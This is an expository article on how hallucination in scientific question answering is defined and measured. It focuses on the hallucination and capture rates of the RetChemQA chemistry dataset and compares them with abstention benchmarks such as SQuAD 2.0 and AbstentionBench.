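# Measuring hallucination in question answering from scientific literature: hallucination rates, capture rates and their limits

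## Question answering from scientific papers and the meanings of hallucination

Hallucination is the common name for language model output that is fluent and sounds informed but is false, unsupported by the document it should be based on, or both. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Scientists encounter hallucination when they use these models to answer questions from papers they have not read. Evaluators try to measure it with a hallucination rate, the share of outputs that contain this kind of error, but researchers have proposed several conflicting rules for what counts as one.

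### Where an answer comes from

In closed-book answering, the simplest arrangement, the model receives only a question. It answers from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which retain part of what the training text contained. This method is weak on obscure facts. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial legal research tools, describe a model asked for the year of a court decision. If the case is obscure, the training text may contain little or nothing about it, but the model can still produce a realistic year. The same can happen with a melting point reported in only one old paper.

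A user can instead paste the paper into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question, so that the model can copy the figure from it. The parameters still influence every word, though, so an answer can mix the paper's content with material from training without showing which is which.

A third arrangement suits someone who does not know which paper holds the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) joined a trained model to a searchable collection of text and gave the method its name. In a typical system, software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with those of the stored passages, and adds the closest matches to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from the question and the passages. Operators can replace the collection when the facts change, without retraining the model.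 Ai2, the research institute behind one such system for scientific literature, complains in *Now in Nature* (2026) that general-purpose models often cite irrelevant work or make sources up when a scientist asks for evidence.

Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, splits the process into three steps: finding the right evidence, trusting the right source, and using the right passage from those retrieved. A failure at any step can produce the same wrong answer. To tell which step failed, an experimenter can give the model a verified passage, replace it with a plausible false one, or move the passage within the prompt. Magesh and colleagues describe a case where several things failed at once. They asked a LexisNexis tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional.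 The tool retrieved a real case, probably because one party was named Luther, and attributed it to the judge. Across their full set of queries, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although the companies had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucination.

A model that answers well from memory can do badly when it has to answer from a supplied document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored fifteen models separately on factual questions from memory, on questions with a search tool, and on long answers that must stay within a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and 36.2% with the document, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. The tests differ in difficulty, so a model's memory score can't be compared directly with its document score. But o3 did better than Gemini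 from memory and worse with the document, and both gaps are far larger than the reported margins of about two points. A hallucination rate measured with the paper in the prompt can therefore be misleading about the same model without the paper.

### Answering questions and writing them

In the familiar task, a person asks a question and the model answers it. People often confuse this with a second task, in which the model is given a paper and writes both the questions and the answers to make datasets for training or testing other models. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SciQAG*, produced 188,042 question-answer pairs this way from 22,743 papers in 24 scientific fields. Their generator lists fifteen keywords for a paper and then writes ten pairs around them. Each pair has to make sense without the paper, because models trained or tested on the dataset will not see the paper.

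Wan and colleagues had another model, GPT-4, score a sample of the pairs on five scales. One scale, "accuracy", measures whether evidence in the paper supports the answer, not whether the paper is right. They also found that about 27% of the generated answers contain numerical information, and that 99.15% of the values in those answers occur somewhere in the source text. This is good evidence that the generator rarely makes up figures, but weaker evidence that the answers are right, since an answer can attach a real number from the paper to the wrong compound.

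A wrong answer to a user's question misleads one person, who may have the paper open and notice, but a wrong answer in a dataset becomes a training example or part of an answer key. Whoever uses the dataset later may have nothing to check the answer against. When a model generates the dataset, the questions can also be faulty. Rampal, Wang and colleagues (2024), who built the chemistry dataset RetChemQA, warn in *Single and Multi-Hop Question-Answering Datasets for Reticular Chemistry with GPT-4-Turbo* that a model may "hallucinate questions", writing pairs that do not come from the supplied paper. Measures designed for answering users' questions do not cover this error, because a human supplies the question in that task.

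### Unsupported, false, or at odds with the training data

The older definitions of hallucination depend only on how the output relates to its source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the idea to one-sentence summaries of news articles. They call a summary hallucinated if the article doesn't support some part of it, even if that part is true, but they exempt paraphrase and anything a reader could infer. For example, one summary in their study dates a London mayoral election to 2016. The year is correct, but they count it as a factual hallucination because the article doesn't give it.

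Maynez and colleagues also sorted hallucinations by where the material came from. Intrinsic hallucinations rework something in the document into a claim it does not support, and extrinsic ones add material the document lacks. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) draws the distinction more sharply, defining intrinsic output as contradicting the source and extrinsic output as neither supported nor contradicted by it. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives the date as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article does not mention Chinese vaccine trials, a claim about them in its summary is extrinsic, though it may well be true. Ji and colleagues use faithfulness for agreement with the source and factuality for agreement with the facts of the world. They note that some researchers treat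 the source as the fact, in which case the two words mean the same thing.

Maynez and colleagues measured how often unsupported statements are also false. Three annotators judged each of 2,500 summaries, written by four systems and by journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. Treating "unsupported" as "false" would therefore usually have been right in these summaries. It is presumably less safe the more a model has absorbed in training, because even in 2020 the systems pretrained on a large body of general text had the highest share of true additions.

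Once people began asking models open questions without supplying a document, they increasingly used "hallucination" to mean a false statement. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into factuality hallucination, such as crediting Edison with the telephone, and faithfulness hallucination, where the output departs from the user's instruction or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the same two categories. An answer copied exactly from a mistaken paper is a hallucination under this scheme but not under the rule of Maynez and colleagues.

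Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that the scheme conflates two problems. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or prompt, so a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has not hallucinated. They treat factuality as a separate problem, which evaluators judge against an outside authority. One of their reasons is that the truth changes over time and people dispute it, whereas the training data and the prompt give a reference point internal to the model. Another is that the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when uncertain will hallucinate less, but it will not know more.

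In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues keep the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but redefine them. Extrinsic hallucination is now inconsistency with the training data. Intrinsic hallucination is inconsistency with the prompt, including statements that the prompt neither supports nor contradicts. An unsupported addition to a summary is therefore extrinsic in the 2022 survey but can be intrinsic in *HalluLens*, although Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung co-wrote both papers.

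Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. A model writes their test questions and reference answers from Wikipedia pages, and 2.8% of the reference answers were wrong in the subset they checked. To test questions that the training data cannot answer, they ask about animals, medicines and products that do not exist. This approach is harder to apply to research papers, because a reader usually cannot tell whether a model trained on a given paper, and the model cannot have trained on papers that appeared after its training. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) takes the comparison with training data further by counting any statement, even a true one, as a hallucination if no training text supports it. Read literally, its formula tests one text at a time, so a true conclusion that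 follows only from two papers together would count as a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues try to settle the dispute by making evaluators state their assumptions. In their example, a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation may judge that the reply contradicts the source, while a researcher on open question answering may judge it true. Liu and colleagues want every evaluator to declare which body of facts serves as the reference, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those declarations. Claims can also be unknown, and unknown claims do not count. An addition that the source paper neither supports nor contradicts is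 therefore not a hallucination, unless the evaluator also declares the paper to be complete.

### The case for expert definitions

Somebody has to choose and apply the rule for what counts as a hallucination, and sellers will choose a convenient one. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues found true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, want subject experts involved from the start of test design. They define a hallucination as an unqualified statement that a competent human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified.

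Their evidence is a case study of 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis, with answers from a political consultant, a physician and the model GPT-3.5 Turbo. They scored all the answers automatically for hallucination. In medicine the physician scored considerably worse than the model, because the scores penalised the way doctors talk. His answers scored 14.93 for density of factual claims, against 4.97 for the model, and zero for references to evidence. When the researchers pressed him for a source, he replied "med school".

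This is thin support for the proposal. It rests on one physician and an old model, and it discredits only a set of automatic scores. It also fits poorly with the proposed definition, because the physician cited no sources and the definition treats a statement without a cited source as unverified. Norman and colleagues concede that experts charge several hundred dollars an hour, but reply that expert questions and answers can be reused for many generations of models. For chemistry, the exemption for inference may provide a better argument, because how much a reader can infer from a source depends on the reader. If a methods section reports heating porous crystals under vacuum, a chemist infers that solvent left the pores. An annotator without that training, looking for the word "solvent", would mark an answer that says so as unsupported.

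### Two yes/no questions

Evaluators can avoid much of the disagreement over the word "hallucination" by asking instead whether the source supports the answer and whether the answer is correct. Magesh and colleagues divide answers to legal questions along similar lines, and call a response hallucinated if it is incorrect or cites a source that does not support it. An answer can meet either criterion without meeting the other. In an example from Huang, a user asks who holds an office now, but the passage names the previous holder. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but incorrect, while giving the new holder's name is correct but unsupported by the passage.

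For a question about a scientific paper, the source is the paper and its supplementary information. An answer is grounded if the source supports it, whether or not it is true. It is correct if it is true and fully answers the question, whether or not the source supports it. This definition of correctness is stricter than the legal study's, which accepted answers that were true but incomplete.

In an invented example, researchers grew crystals of a porous solid in the solvent dimethylformamide for 24 hours at 100 °C. Their paper misprints the solvent's boiling point as 135 °C instead of 153 °C.

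| Does the source support the answer? | Is it correct? | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | At what temperature did the crystals grow? | 100 °C |
| Yes | No | At what temperature does the solvent boil? | 135 °C |
| No | Yes | At what temperature does the solvent boil? | 153 °C |
| No | No | How long did the crystals grow? | 48 hours |

An evaluator who defines hallucination as unsupported content flags the answers 153 °C and 48 hours, while one who defines it as false content flags 135 °C and 48 hours. Both report a hallucination rate of 50%, but the only answer they both flag is 48 hours.

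## The four labels of RetChemQA and the hallucination rate built on them

Rampal and colleagues checked part of RetChemQA, the chemistry dataset for which OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the questions and the answers. For each question-answer pair, they asked whether the answer is correct and whether the model drew the whole pair from the source. They gave each of the four possible combinations of yes and no a label, and their hallucination rate is a ratio of the counts under those labels. The evaluator in the example of the porous crystals also asks whether the answer is correct, but the evaluator's other question is whether the source supports the answer.

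### Papers, prompts and pairs

RetChemQA covers reticular chemistry, in which chemists build extended crystals by joining molecular pieces with strong bonds. The best-known of these crystals are metal-organic frameworks, or MOFs. Metal ions form their corners and long carbon-based molecules connect them, leaving large cavities that can capture carbon dioxide or collect water from desert air. Chemists have made tens of thousands of MOFs (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025). Omar Yaghi, a senior author of RetChemQA, shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two other pioneers of the field. The dataset concentrates on the synthesis conditions a chemist needs to make a MOF, such as the solvents, the amount of each ingredient, the temperature and the time.

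Rampal and colleagues started from a catalogue that links 122,738 MOFs to 51,046 papers. They removed entries that did not identify a paper, then kept only papers from mainstream publishers, and then only those from certain journals, which left 2,530. About half of these (1,283) come from the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and 593 from *Angewandte Chemie*, so the results mostly reflect how the model handled papers from two journals.

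For each paper, a program extracted the text of the article and its supplementary information and put all of it in the prompt, so there was no search step that could miss the relevant passage. For 653 papers from the publisher Wiley, the prompt contained only the article, because the researchers could not download the supplements automatically.

The researchers prompted GPT-4 Turbo to find the synthesis conditions and write 20 question-answer pairs based on them: six factual, seven true-or-false and seven that need reasoning. They also had it record each question's type and difficulty. They ran the papers through the model twice. The first run produced single-hop questions, which take one step of reasoning and can often be answered from one sentence. The second produced multi-hop questions, which need information from several places in the article and supplement.

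One paper in the collection describes ZIFs, a family of MOFs. A single-hop question about it concerns the temperature range at which the chemists heated ZIF-11 before a gas test, and a single passage contains the answer. A multi-hop question concerns the temperature range for making ZIFs in general. The model's answer, 85–150 °C, appears nowhere in the paper and has to be assembled from the recipes for individual ZIFs. The paper gives 140 °C for a typical synthesis, so a reader who stopped there would get the answer wrong.

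Replacing "single-hop" with "multi-hop" in the prompt hardly changed the output. The researchers then added a longer explanation that a multi-hop question always involves different parts of the paper. This greatly reduced the overlap between the single-hop and multi-hop sets but did not remove it.

Processing failed for 34 papers in the single-hop run and 56 in the multi-hop run. Some outputs were not in the required file format, and in one case the model stopped early with the note "Add more questions as needed". The remaining papers yielded 48,454 single-hop and 41,097 multi-hop pairs, or 89,551 in total. That is about 19 and 17 pairs per paper, slightly fewer than the 20 specified in the prompt. Generating one dataset cost about 40 cents per paper.

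Question-answering datasets often include the passage that each answer rests on. Rampal and colleagues left these passages out to avoid copyright problems with the publishers, and recommend using the whole paper instead. Each file has the paper's identifier in its name, so users can find the source, but they have to obtain it separately before checking anything. On *RetChemQA*, the web page where they distribute the data, Rampal, Wang and colleagues also warn that some questions come from unrelated sections of a PDF, and that some PDFs were only partly processed, so all their question-answer pairs come from a small portion of the text.

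### When the model writes the question

Rampal and colleagues could not assume that the model's questions were sound, because GPT-4 Turbo might ask about a measurement that the paper never reports and then supply a value for it. The fixed quota may have encouraged this, since a short paper might not contain twenty facts about synthesis.

A score for answers alone is poorly suited to a question-answer pair with no basis in the paper. If the evaluator marks the answer wrong, the pair counts as an ordinary wrong answer, even though the paper contains nothing to correct it with. If the answer happens to be true, the evaluator marks it right and the pair stays in the dataset. Rampal and colleagues therefore wanted a measure in which the evaluator checks where the pair came from before checking the answer.

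They also had a problem with vocabulary. Evaluators commonly borrow four terms from yes/no tests such as medical screening: true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the test's result, and "true" and "false" indicate whether that result was correct. A false negative, for example, is a negative result for a patient who has the disease. These terms suit true-or-false questions but not a question like "At what temperature did the crystals grow?", which has no negative answer.

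Rampal and colleagues kept the four terms but changed their meaning. In RetChemQA, "positive" or "negative" indicates whether the model drew the question-answer pair from the source, and "true" or "false" indicates whether it handled the answer correctly. Standard formulas therefore no longer work. In medical screening, for example, TP / (TP + FN) is the share of sick patients that the test detects. With RetChemQA's labels, the same formula measures nothing useful because it mixes sound pairs with badly handled out-of-context ones.

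### Labelling a pair

A labeller first checks whether the question comes from the source. If it does, the question-answer pair is a true positive (TP) when the answer is fully correct and a false positive (FP) when the answer is wrong or partial.

If the question does not come from the source, the pair is out of context, and its label depends on the answer. If the model handled the question properly, for instance by replying that it cannot answer from the information provided, the pair is a true negative (TN). Otherwise, it is a false negative (FN).

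We can illustrate each label with the invented paper about porous crystals grown in dimethylformamide for 24 hours at 100 °C. Suppose the paper does not mention the crystals' surface area.

| Question | Answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| At what temperature did the crystals grow? | 100 °C | TP | The paper gives this temperature |
| In which solvent did the crystals grow, and for how long? | In dimethylformamide | FP | The answer leaves out the 24 hours |
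| What was the surface area of the crystals? | The text does not give it | TN | The question has no basis in the paper, and the answer recognises this |
| What was the surface area of the crystals? | 1,200 square metres per gram | FN | The question has no basis in the paper, and the answer invents a value |

An answer that names only two of three solvents gets the label FP, as does one that names a solvent that was not used. This strict rule is defensible for synthesis conditions, because a chemist who leaves out a solvent may not get the crystal. But it means the FP count includes omissions as well as false statements.

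The labeller also treats a pair as out of context if it is the wrong type, for example if the model files a reasoning question under true-or-false or writes a single-hop question when the prompt called for a multi-hop one. Rampal and colleagues intend this as a penalty for ignoring the instructions. A pair can therefore be based on the paper, have a correct answer and still count as hallucinated. If the model wrote "True or false: the crystals grew at 100 °C", answered "true" and filed the question under reasoning, the pair would count towards the hallucination rate, presumably as a TN. Few definitions of hallucination are this broad. The closest is the category of faithfulness hallucination in the 2023 survey by Huang, Yu and colleagues, which includes departures from the user's instructions.

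The check on where a question-answer pair came from is also indirect. A labeller can't observe whether GPT-4 Turbo took a fact from the prompt or from its training, and the name of a common solvent could come from either. In practice, the labeller can only check whether the source contains the information in the pair.

That check can go wrong when the labeller and the model had different texts. Rampal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated evaluation agent for Q&A pairs and reticular synthesis conditions*, found that some of the PDF files contained more than one paper. A labeller who read only the intended paper would call a question about the second one out of context, even though the second paper was in the prompt.

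Papers from the same research group have treated out-of-context pairs with true answers differently. In *Comparison of LLMs in extracting synthesis conditions and generating Q&A datasets*, Shi, Rampal and colleagues (2025) label an out-of-context pair TN either if the model recognises that the question is invented or if the answer happens to be correct. A later summary of the labels by Rampal and colleagues mentions only the first case. The choice affects the capture rate but not the hallucination rate, which adds TN and FN together.

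### The four ratios

After labelling, the evaluator counts the pairs under each label. With N for the total, TP + FP + TN + FN, Rampal and colleagues define four measures:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N
- Precision = TP / N
- Hallucination rate = (TN + FN) / N
- Hallucination capture rate = TN / (TN + FN)

The hallucination rate is the share of all pairs that are out of context. The capture rate is the share of those out-of-context pairs that the model handled correctly, so it has a much smaller denominator than the other three measures.

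Rampal and colleagues calculate precision by dividing TP by the total number of pairs, so every out-of-context pair lowers it, even one that the model handled well. In most of machine learning, precision is TP / (TP + FP), which with these labels would be the share of correct answers among the in-context pairs. The body of the Rampal paper misprints the denominator, with FN twice and TN missing. Its results table has the correct version, and Shi and colleagues give the same formula.

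This unusual form of precision is probably the most useful of the four for building a dataset, because it is the share of pairs that can be kept unchanged. Accuracy also counts a pair as correct when the question has no basis in the paper and the model declines to answer it, although a later model would learn no chemistry from that pair.

Accuracy exceeds precision by TN / N, which equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the capture rate. Precision and the hallucination rate add up to 100% minus FP / N, the share of all pairs that are in-context but have wrong or partial answers. The hallucination rate does not count these pairs. Shi and colleagues replace the hallucination rate with its complement, (TP + FP) / N, which they call groundedness, so a groundedness of 97% is a hallucination rate of 3%.

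### A worked example from 252 papers

In their 2025 paper, Rampal and colleagues tested an automated judge against human labels for single-hop pairs from 252 randomly chosen papers. The supporting information lists 4,861 TP, 141 FP, 20 TN and 121 FN for this set, a total of 5,143 pairs.

The out-of-context pairs are the TN and FN pairs (20 + 121 = 141). By coincidence, there are also 141 FP pairs, but their questions do come from the source.

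| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 141 / 5,143 | 2.7% |
| Capture rate | 20 / 141 | 14.2% |
| Accuracy | (4,861 + 20) / 5,143 | 94.9% |
| Precision | 4,861 / 5,143 | 94.5% |

The usual formula for precision would give 4,861 / 5,002, or 97.2%, while the misprinted one would give 92.7%. A reader who compares RetChemQA's precision with another study's could easily mistake a difference in formulas for a difference between models.

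The rule about question types can change the rates even when the questions and answers stay the same. Suppose that, with the same counts, the model had put one correct true-or-false pair under the wrong type in one paper out of ten. About 25 pairs would move from TP to TN. The hallucination rate would rise from 2.7% to 3.2%, precision would fall to 94.0%, and the capture rate would nearly double, to 27.1%. Accuracy would stay at 94.9% because it counts TP and TN alike.

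### The published rates

The figures in the original 2024 paper come from a manual check of 265 papers for the single-hop set and 233 for the multi-hop set, about a tenth of each. At the average number of pairs per paper, that is roughly 5,100 and 3,900 pairs. Rampal and colleagues later reported that people had checked about 2,500 pairs across both sets, which is hard to reconcile with the 5,143 pairs in the worked example alone.

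| Set | Papers checked | Accuracy | Precision | Hallucination rate | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 265 | 0.948 | 0.943 | 0.028 | 0.217 |
| Multi-hop | 233 | 0.983 | 0.934 | 0.055 | 0.841 |

The single-hop figures are close to those in the worked example, except for the capture rate. The hallucination rate for multi-hop pairs is about twice the single-hop rate. Rampal and colleagues attribute the weaker multi-hop performance to the difficulty of the task, since the model has to reason in several steps to write such a question. They also note that the model followed the instruction to write 20 pairs less closely for the multi-hop set.

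The rule about question types could also explain the doubling. Single-hop questions kept appearing in the multi-hop set, and the labellers had to count them as out of context even when they matched the paper. Different team members also led the two evaluations and may not have been equally strict. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated twice as many questions when the task was harder.

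The single-hop set has higher precision and a lower hallucination rate, but the multi-hop set has higher accuracy because accuracy also counts out-of-context pairs that the model handled correctly. Someone who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose the multi-hop pairs as the cleaner dataset.

The multi-hop figures are also slightly inconsistent. Accuracy minus precision should equal the share of TN pairs, which here is 0.049. Dividing that by the hallucination rate of 0.055 gives a capture rate of about 0.89, not 0.841, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. It might arise if the researchers averaged some of the ratios over papers instead of pooling all the pairs. The discrepancy amounts to only about ten pairs, so it barely affects the comparison between the two sets.

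All these rates were measured on questions that the model itself generated, and such questions can leave out the difficult parts of a paper. In a separate task with less freedom over what to cover, Rampal and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to extract the synthesis conditions for every material in a paper. In a manual check of 238 papers, the extracted conditions were complete and correct for 79.4% of materials. This standard is stricter, because one missing amount makes a material's entry count as a failure. Even so, a precision of 94% on model-generated questions is a poor guide to how well the model would answer a chemist's questions.

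### An early model and its successors

The results are specific to GPT-4 Turbo, which generated the data in March 2024, according to Shi and colleagues. They compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using 50 randomly chosen papers for each task, and chemists checked every question-answer pair. On single-hop questions, Claude and Gemini both scored above 99% for accuracy, groundedness and precision, which means a hallucination rate below 1%. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was therefore not typical of what a language model could do with these papers, even in 2024.

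GPT-4 Turbo's groundedness in that comparison was 92.6%, which gives a hallucination rate of 7.4%, compared with 2.8% in the original paper. Shi and colleagues took the model's results from the RetChemQA evaluation, so a new model version or prompt can't explain the difference. The choice of papers probably explains it, since a few papers with many out-of-context pairs would raise the rate in a sample of 50.

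Nobody can now repeat the original run, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists gpt-4-0125-preview, the version used to generate RetChemQA, for shutdown on 26 March 2026. Rampal and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite the multi-hop prompt to keep out single-hop questions. In 2025 they reported that the new prompt worked much better and that they had adopted it for RetChemQA. The multi-hop rate of 0.055 applies to pairs from the old prompt, so pairs from the new one would need their own manual check.

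## The capture rate and what it credits

The hallucination capture rate is the share of out-of-context pairs labelled TN. Rampal and colleagues describe it as the model's ability to identify and correct a question it has made up. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22% on single-hop pairs and 84% on multi-hop pairs. The meaning of these scores depends on the definition of TN, and the same research group has defined it in three ways.

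### Three definitions of TN

In 2024, Rampal and colleagues labelled an out-of-context pair TN if its answer was correct. Their example is a refusal, "I cannot answer this question from the information provided", but correctness is the only test on their flowchart. Shi and colleagues later accepted a correct answer, a reply that the question is unrelated to the paper, or a reply that the model doesn't know. Rampal and colleagues define TN more narrowly in the supplement to their 2025 paper on automated judges. The model has to recognise that the question is not based on the source, for example by stating that the source lacks the answer.

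The definition of FN also changed. In 2024 it covered every other out-of-context pair. Shi and colleagues use it when the model fails to identify the question as made up, so a correct answer without a warning fits both of their labels. In the 2025 supplement, an FN requires an incorrect answer, so the same pair fits neither label.

Suppose the invented paper about porous crystals does not give the freezing point of dimethylformamide (about −60 °C), but the model writes a question about it anyway.

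| Answer | 2024 paper | Shi and colleagues | 2025 supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text does not give it | TN | TN | TN |
| About −60 °C | TN | TN or FN | Neither |
| About −20 °C | FN | FN | FN |

The first answer is an abstention, and the second is correct recall from outside the source. Both raise the capture rate under the 2024 definition, but they carry different risks. Readers know to look elsewhere when the model abstains, but they will assume that −60 °C comes from the paper and, with only the paper to hand, can't tell it from −20 °C. Recall also depends on how familiar the fact is, so a model that correctly recalls the properties of a common solvent may still invent the surface area of a crystal that one laboratory made last year.

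Someone building a dataset can easily find and delete abstentions, often by searching for a few phrases. Pairs with recalled answers look just like TP pairs until someone compares them with the paper. Answers can also be right by luck, because seven of the 20 questions in RetChemQA's quota are true-or-false, and a guess at one of those is right about half the time.

There is some evidence that the human labellers did credit recall. When Rampal and colleagues began developing their automated judge, they tried it on a single paper with 11 TP and 9 TN pairs, and the judging models' combined verdict was TP for all 20. The models continued to rely on general domain knowledge even after the researchers added an instruction not to. A judge would be unlikely to mistake "the text does not give it" for a correct answer from the paper. Many of the nine TN answers were probably true statements of general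 chemistry, which the labellers called TN under the broad definition. This is an inference from the judges' mistakes on one paper, but it suggests that the narrow wording in the supplement doesn't describe how people had labelled the data.

### Capture rates for three models

Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 papers per task by having experts label about 6,000 pairs. A question counts as ungrounded if the model made it up or drew it from common sense, and a model often answers common-sense questions correctly.

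On single-hop pairs, the capture rate was 11.4% for GPT-4 Turbo and 50% for both Claude and Gemini, but the 50% figures are based on very few pairs. Claude and Gemini both scored above 99% for groundedness, so each wrote fewer than ten out-of-context pairs among about 1,000, and a 50% capture rate means at most four of eight were captured. GPT-4 Turbo's rate corresponds to roughly eight of 70. For anyone using the data, the difference between 70 out-of-context pairs and fewer than ten matters much more than the difference in capture rates.

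The experts may also have applied different rules to different models. GPT-4 Turbo's labels came from the RetChemQA project, where a question of the wrong type counted as out of context. Shi and colleagues don't mention that rule in their definitions. They separately count the papers for which a model's output met the prompt's format requirements. On the single-hop task, GPT-4 Turbo met them for 3 of 50 papers, Claude for 29 and Gemini for 44. If the question-type rule applied only to GPT-4 Turbo, some of its out-of-context pairs would have counted as grounded had Claude written them.

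GPT-4 Turbo's capture rate again rose sharply on the multi-hop task. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model was "thinking" more thoroughly in response to the multi-hop prompt. They took the GPT-4 Turbo results from the same evaluation as RetChemQA, so the rise isn't independent support for the pattern in that paper.

### Two explanations of the 84%

Rampal and colleagues propose that GPT-4 Turbo was more cautious on the multi-hop task. They argue that because the task is more complicated, the model hallucinated more questions but answered more carefully and caught more of its own mistakes. They also report, as evidence, that the model took longer to respond to the multi-hop prompt than to the single-hop prompt for the same input.

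Response time is poor evidence of caution in GPT-4 Turbo. The model writes its output one word or piece of a word at a time, with no separate reasoning stage beforehand, so the delay depends mainly on how much it writes and how busy the servers are. Answers that combine several passages probably take more time because they are longer, however careful they are.

Another explanation is possible under the labelling rule. The labellers had to count single-hop questions in the multi-hop set as out of context, so a question-answer pair taken straight from the paper was labelled a TN if its answer was correct. It then counted as a captured hallucination, although the model had neither hallucinated nor detected a mistake. This explanation is inferred from the published rule and rates, and nobody appears to have tested it.

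The published rates show how much misplaced single-hop questions could raise the capture rate. In the single-hop set, 2.8% of pairs were out of context (about 0.6% TN and 2.2% FN). Suppose the multi-hop set had the same TN and FN shares, plus enough correctly answered single-hop questions to bring the out-of-context total to the reported 5.5%. The capture rate would then be 60%, with no change in the model's caution. This would take about 105 misplaced questions in the 233 papers that people checked, or fewer than one for every two papers.

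Misplaced questions alone can't explain the rise from 60% to 84%, because they add TN pairs but don't remove FN pairs, and the FN share fell from 2.2% to about 0.9%. Wrong and partial answers to in-context questions also fell, from 2.9% of all pairs to 1.1%. Either a more careful model or more lenient labellers could have produced both declines, and different people led the two evaluations.

Rampal and colleagues released their labels, so anyone with access to the papers could settle much of this by reading the answers in the multi-hop TN pairs, of which there should be about 180. If most are refusals, the model was cautious. If most are ordinary answers that the paper supports, to questions that need only one passage, the high capture rate comes largely from the labelling rule. True answers that the paper doesn't support would have come from the model's memory. The newer multi-hop prompt,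 which Rampal and colleagues wrote to keep out single-hop questions, offers another test. If misplaced single-hop questions caused most of the rise, pairs from the new prompt should have a lower hallucination rate and a lower capture rate.

### Questions with no answer in the text

An evaluator can measure abstention more directly by giving the model questions that have no answer in the supplied text. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, made this a standard test with SQuAD 2.0, the second version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 unanswerable questions about paragraphs that already had answerable ones. Each new question had to be relevant to its paragraph, which had to contain a wrong answer of the right type.

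One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker wrote an unanswerable question asking for the treaty's name. A system that looks for the nearest name will give the Bald Eagle Protection Act. About half of all wrong answers to the crowdworkers' unanswerable questions, from both people and systems, exactly matched the plausible answer the crowdworker had marked. The systems of the time detected unanswerable questions much more easily when a program had made them by swapping words or paragraphs.

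For an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0, so an answer recalled from outside the paragraph gets no credit. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 93 really were.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines SQuAD 2.0 with other collections into a test of 20 datasets. One of them, QASPER, is close to the task of answering from scientific literature, since it contains questions about full computer science papers and the model should abstain if the paper lacks the information. The main measure is abstention recall, which is how often the model abstains when it should. It resembles a capture rate under the narrow definition of TN, except that the questions come with the test rather than from the model.

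Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra training in reasoning made models more accurate but worse at abstaining. Llama 3.3 70B had an average accuracy of 0.78 and an abstention recall of 0.66. A version of the same model with reasoning training had an accuracy of 0.81 and a recall of 0.46. Across the two pairs of models they compared, abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning text often expressed doubt or made up the missing information before the model gave a definite answer. Model size made little difference to abstention recall, which was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion.

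These recall figures are approximate because a small language model classified which replies were abstentions. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, and it missed 17% of the abstentions that people had identified. The definition of abstention was also broad, including partial answers and answers with caveats. *Abstain-R1* (2026) supports the main finding, also reporting that larger models and stronger reasoners are not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions, and that training aimed specifically at abstention helps.

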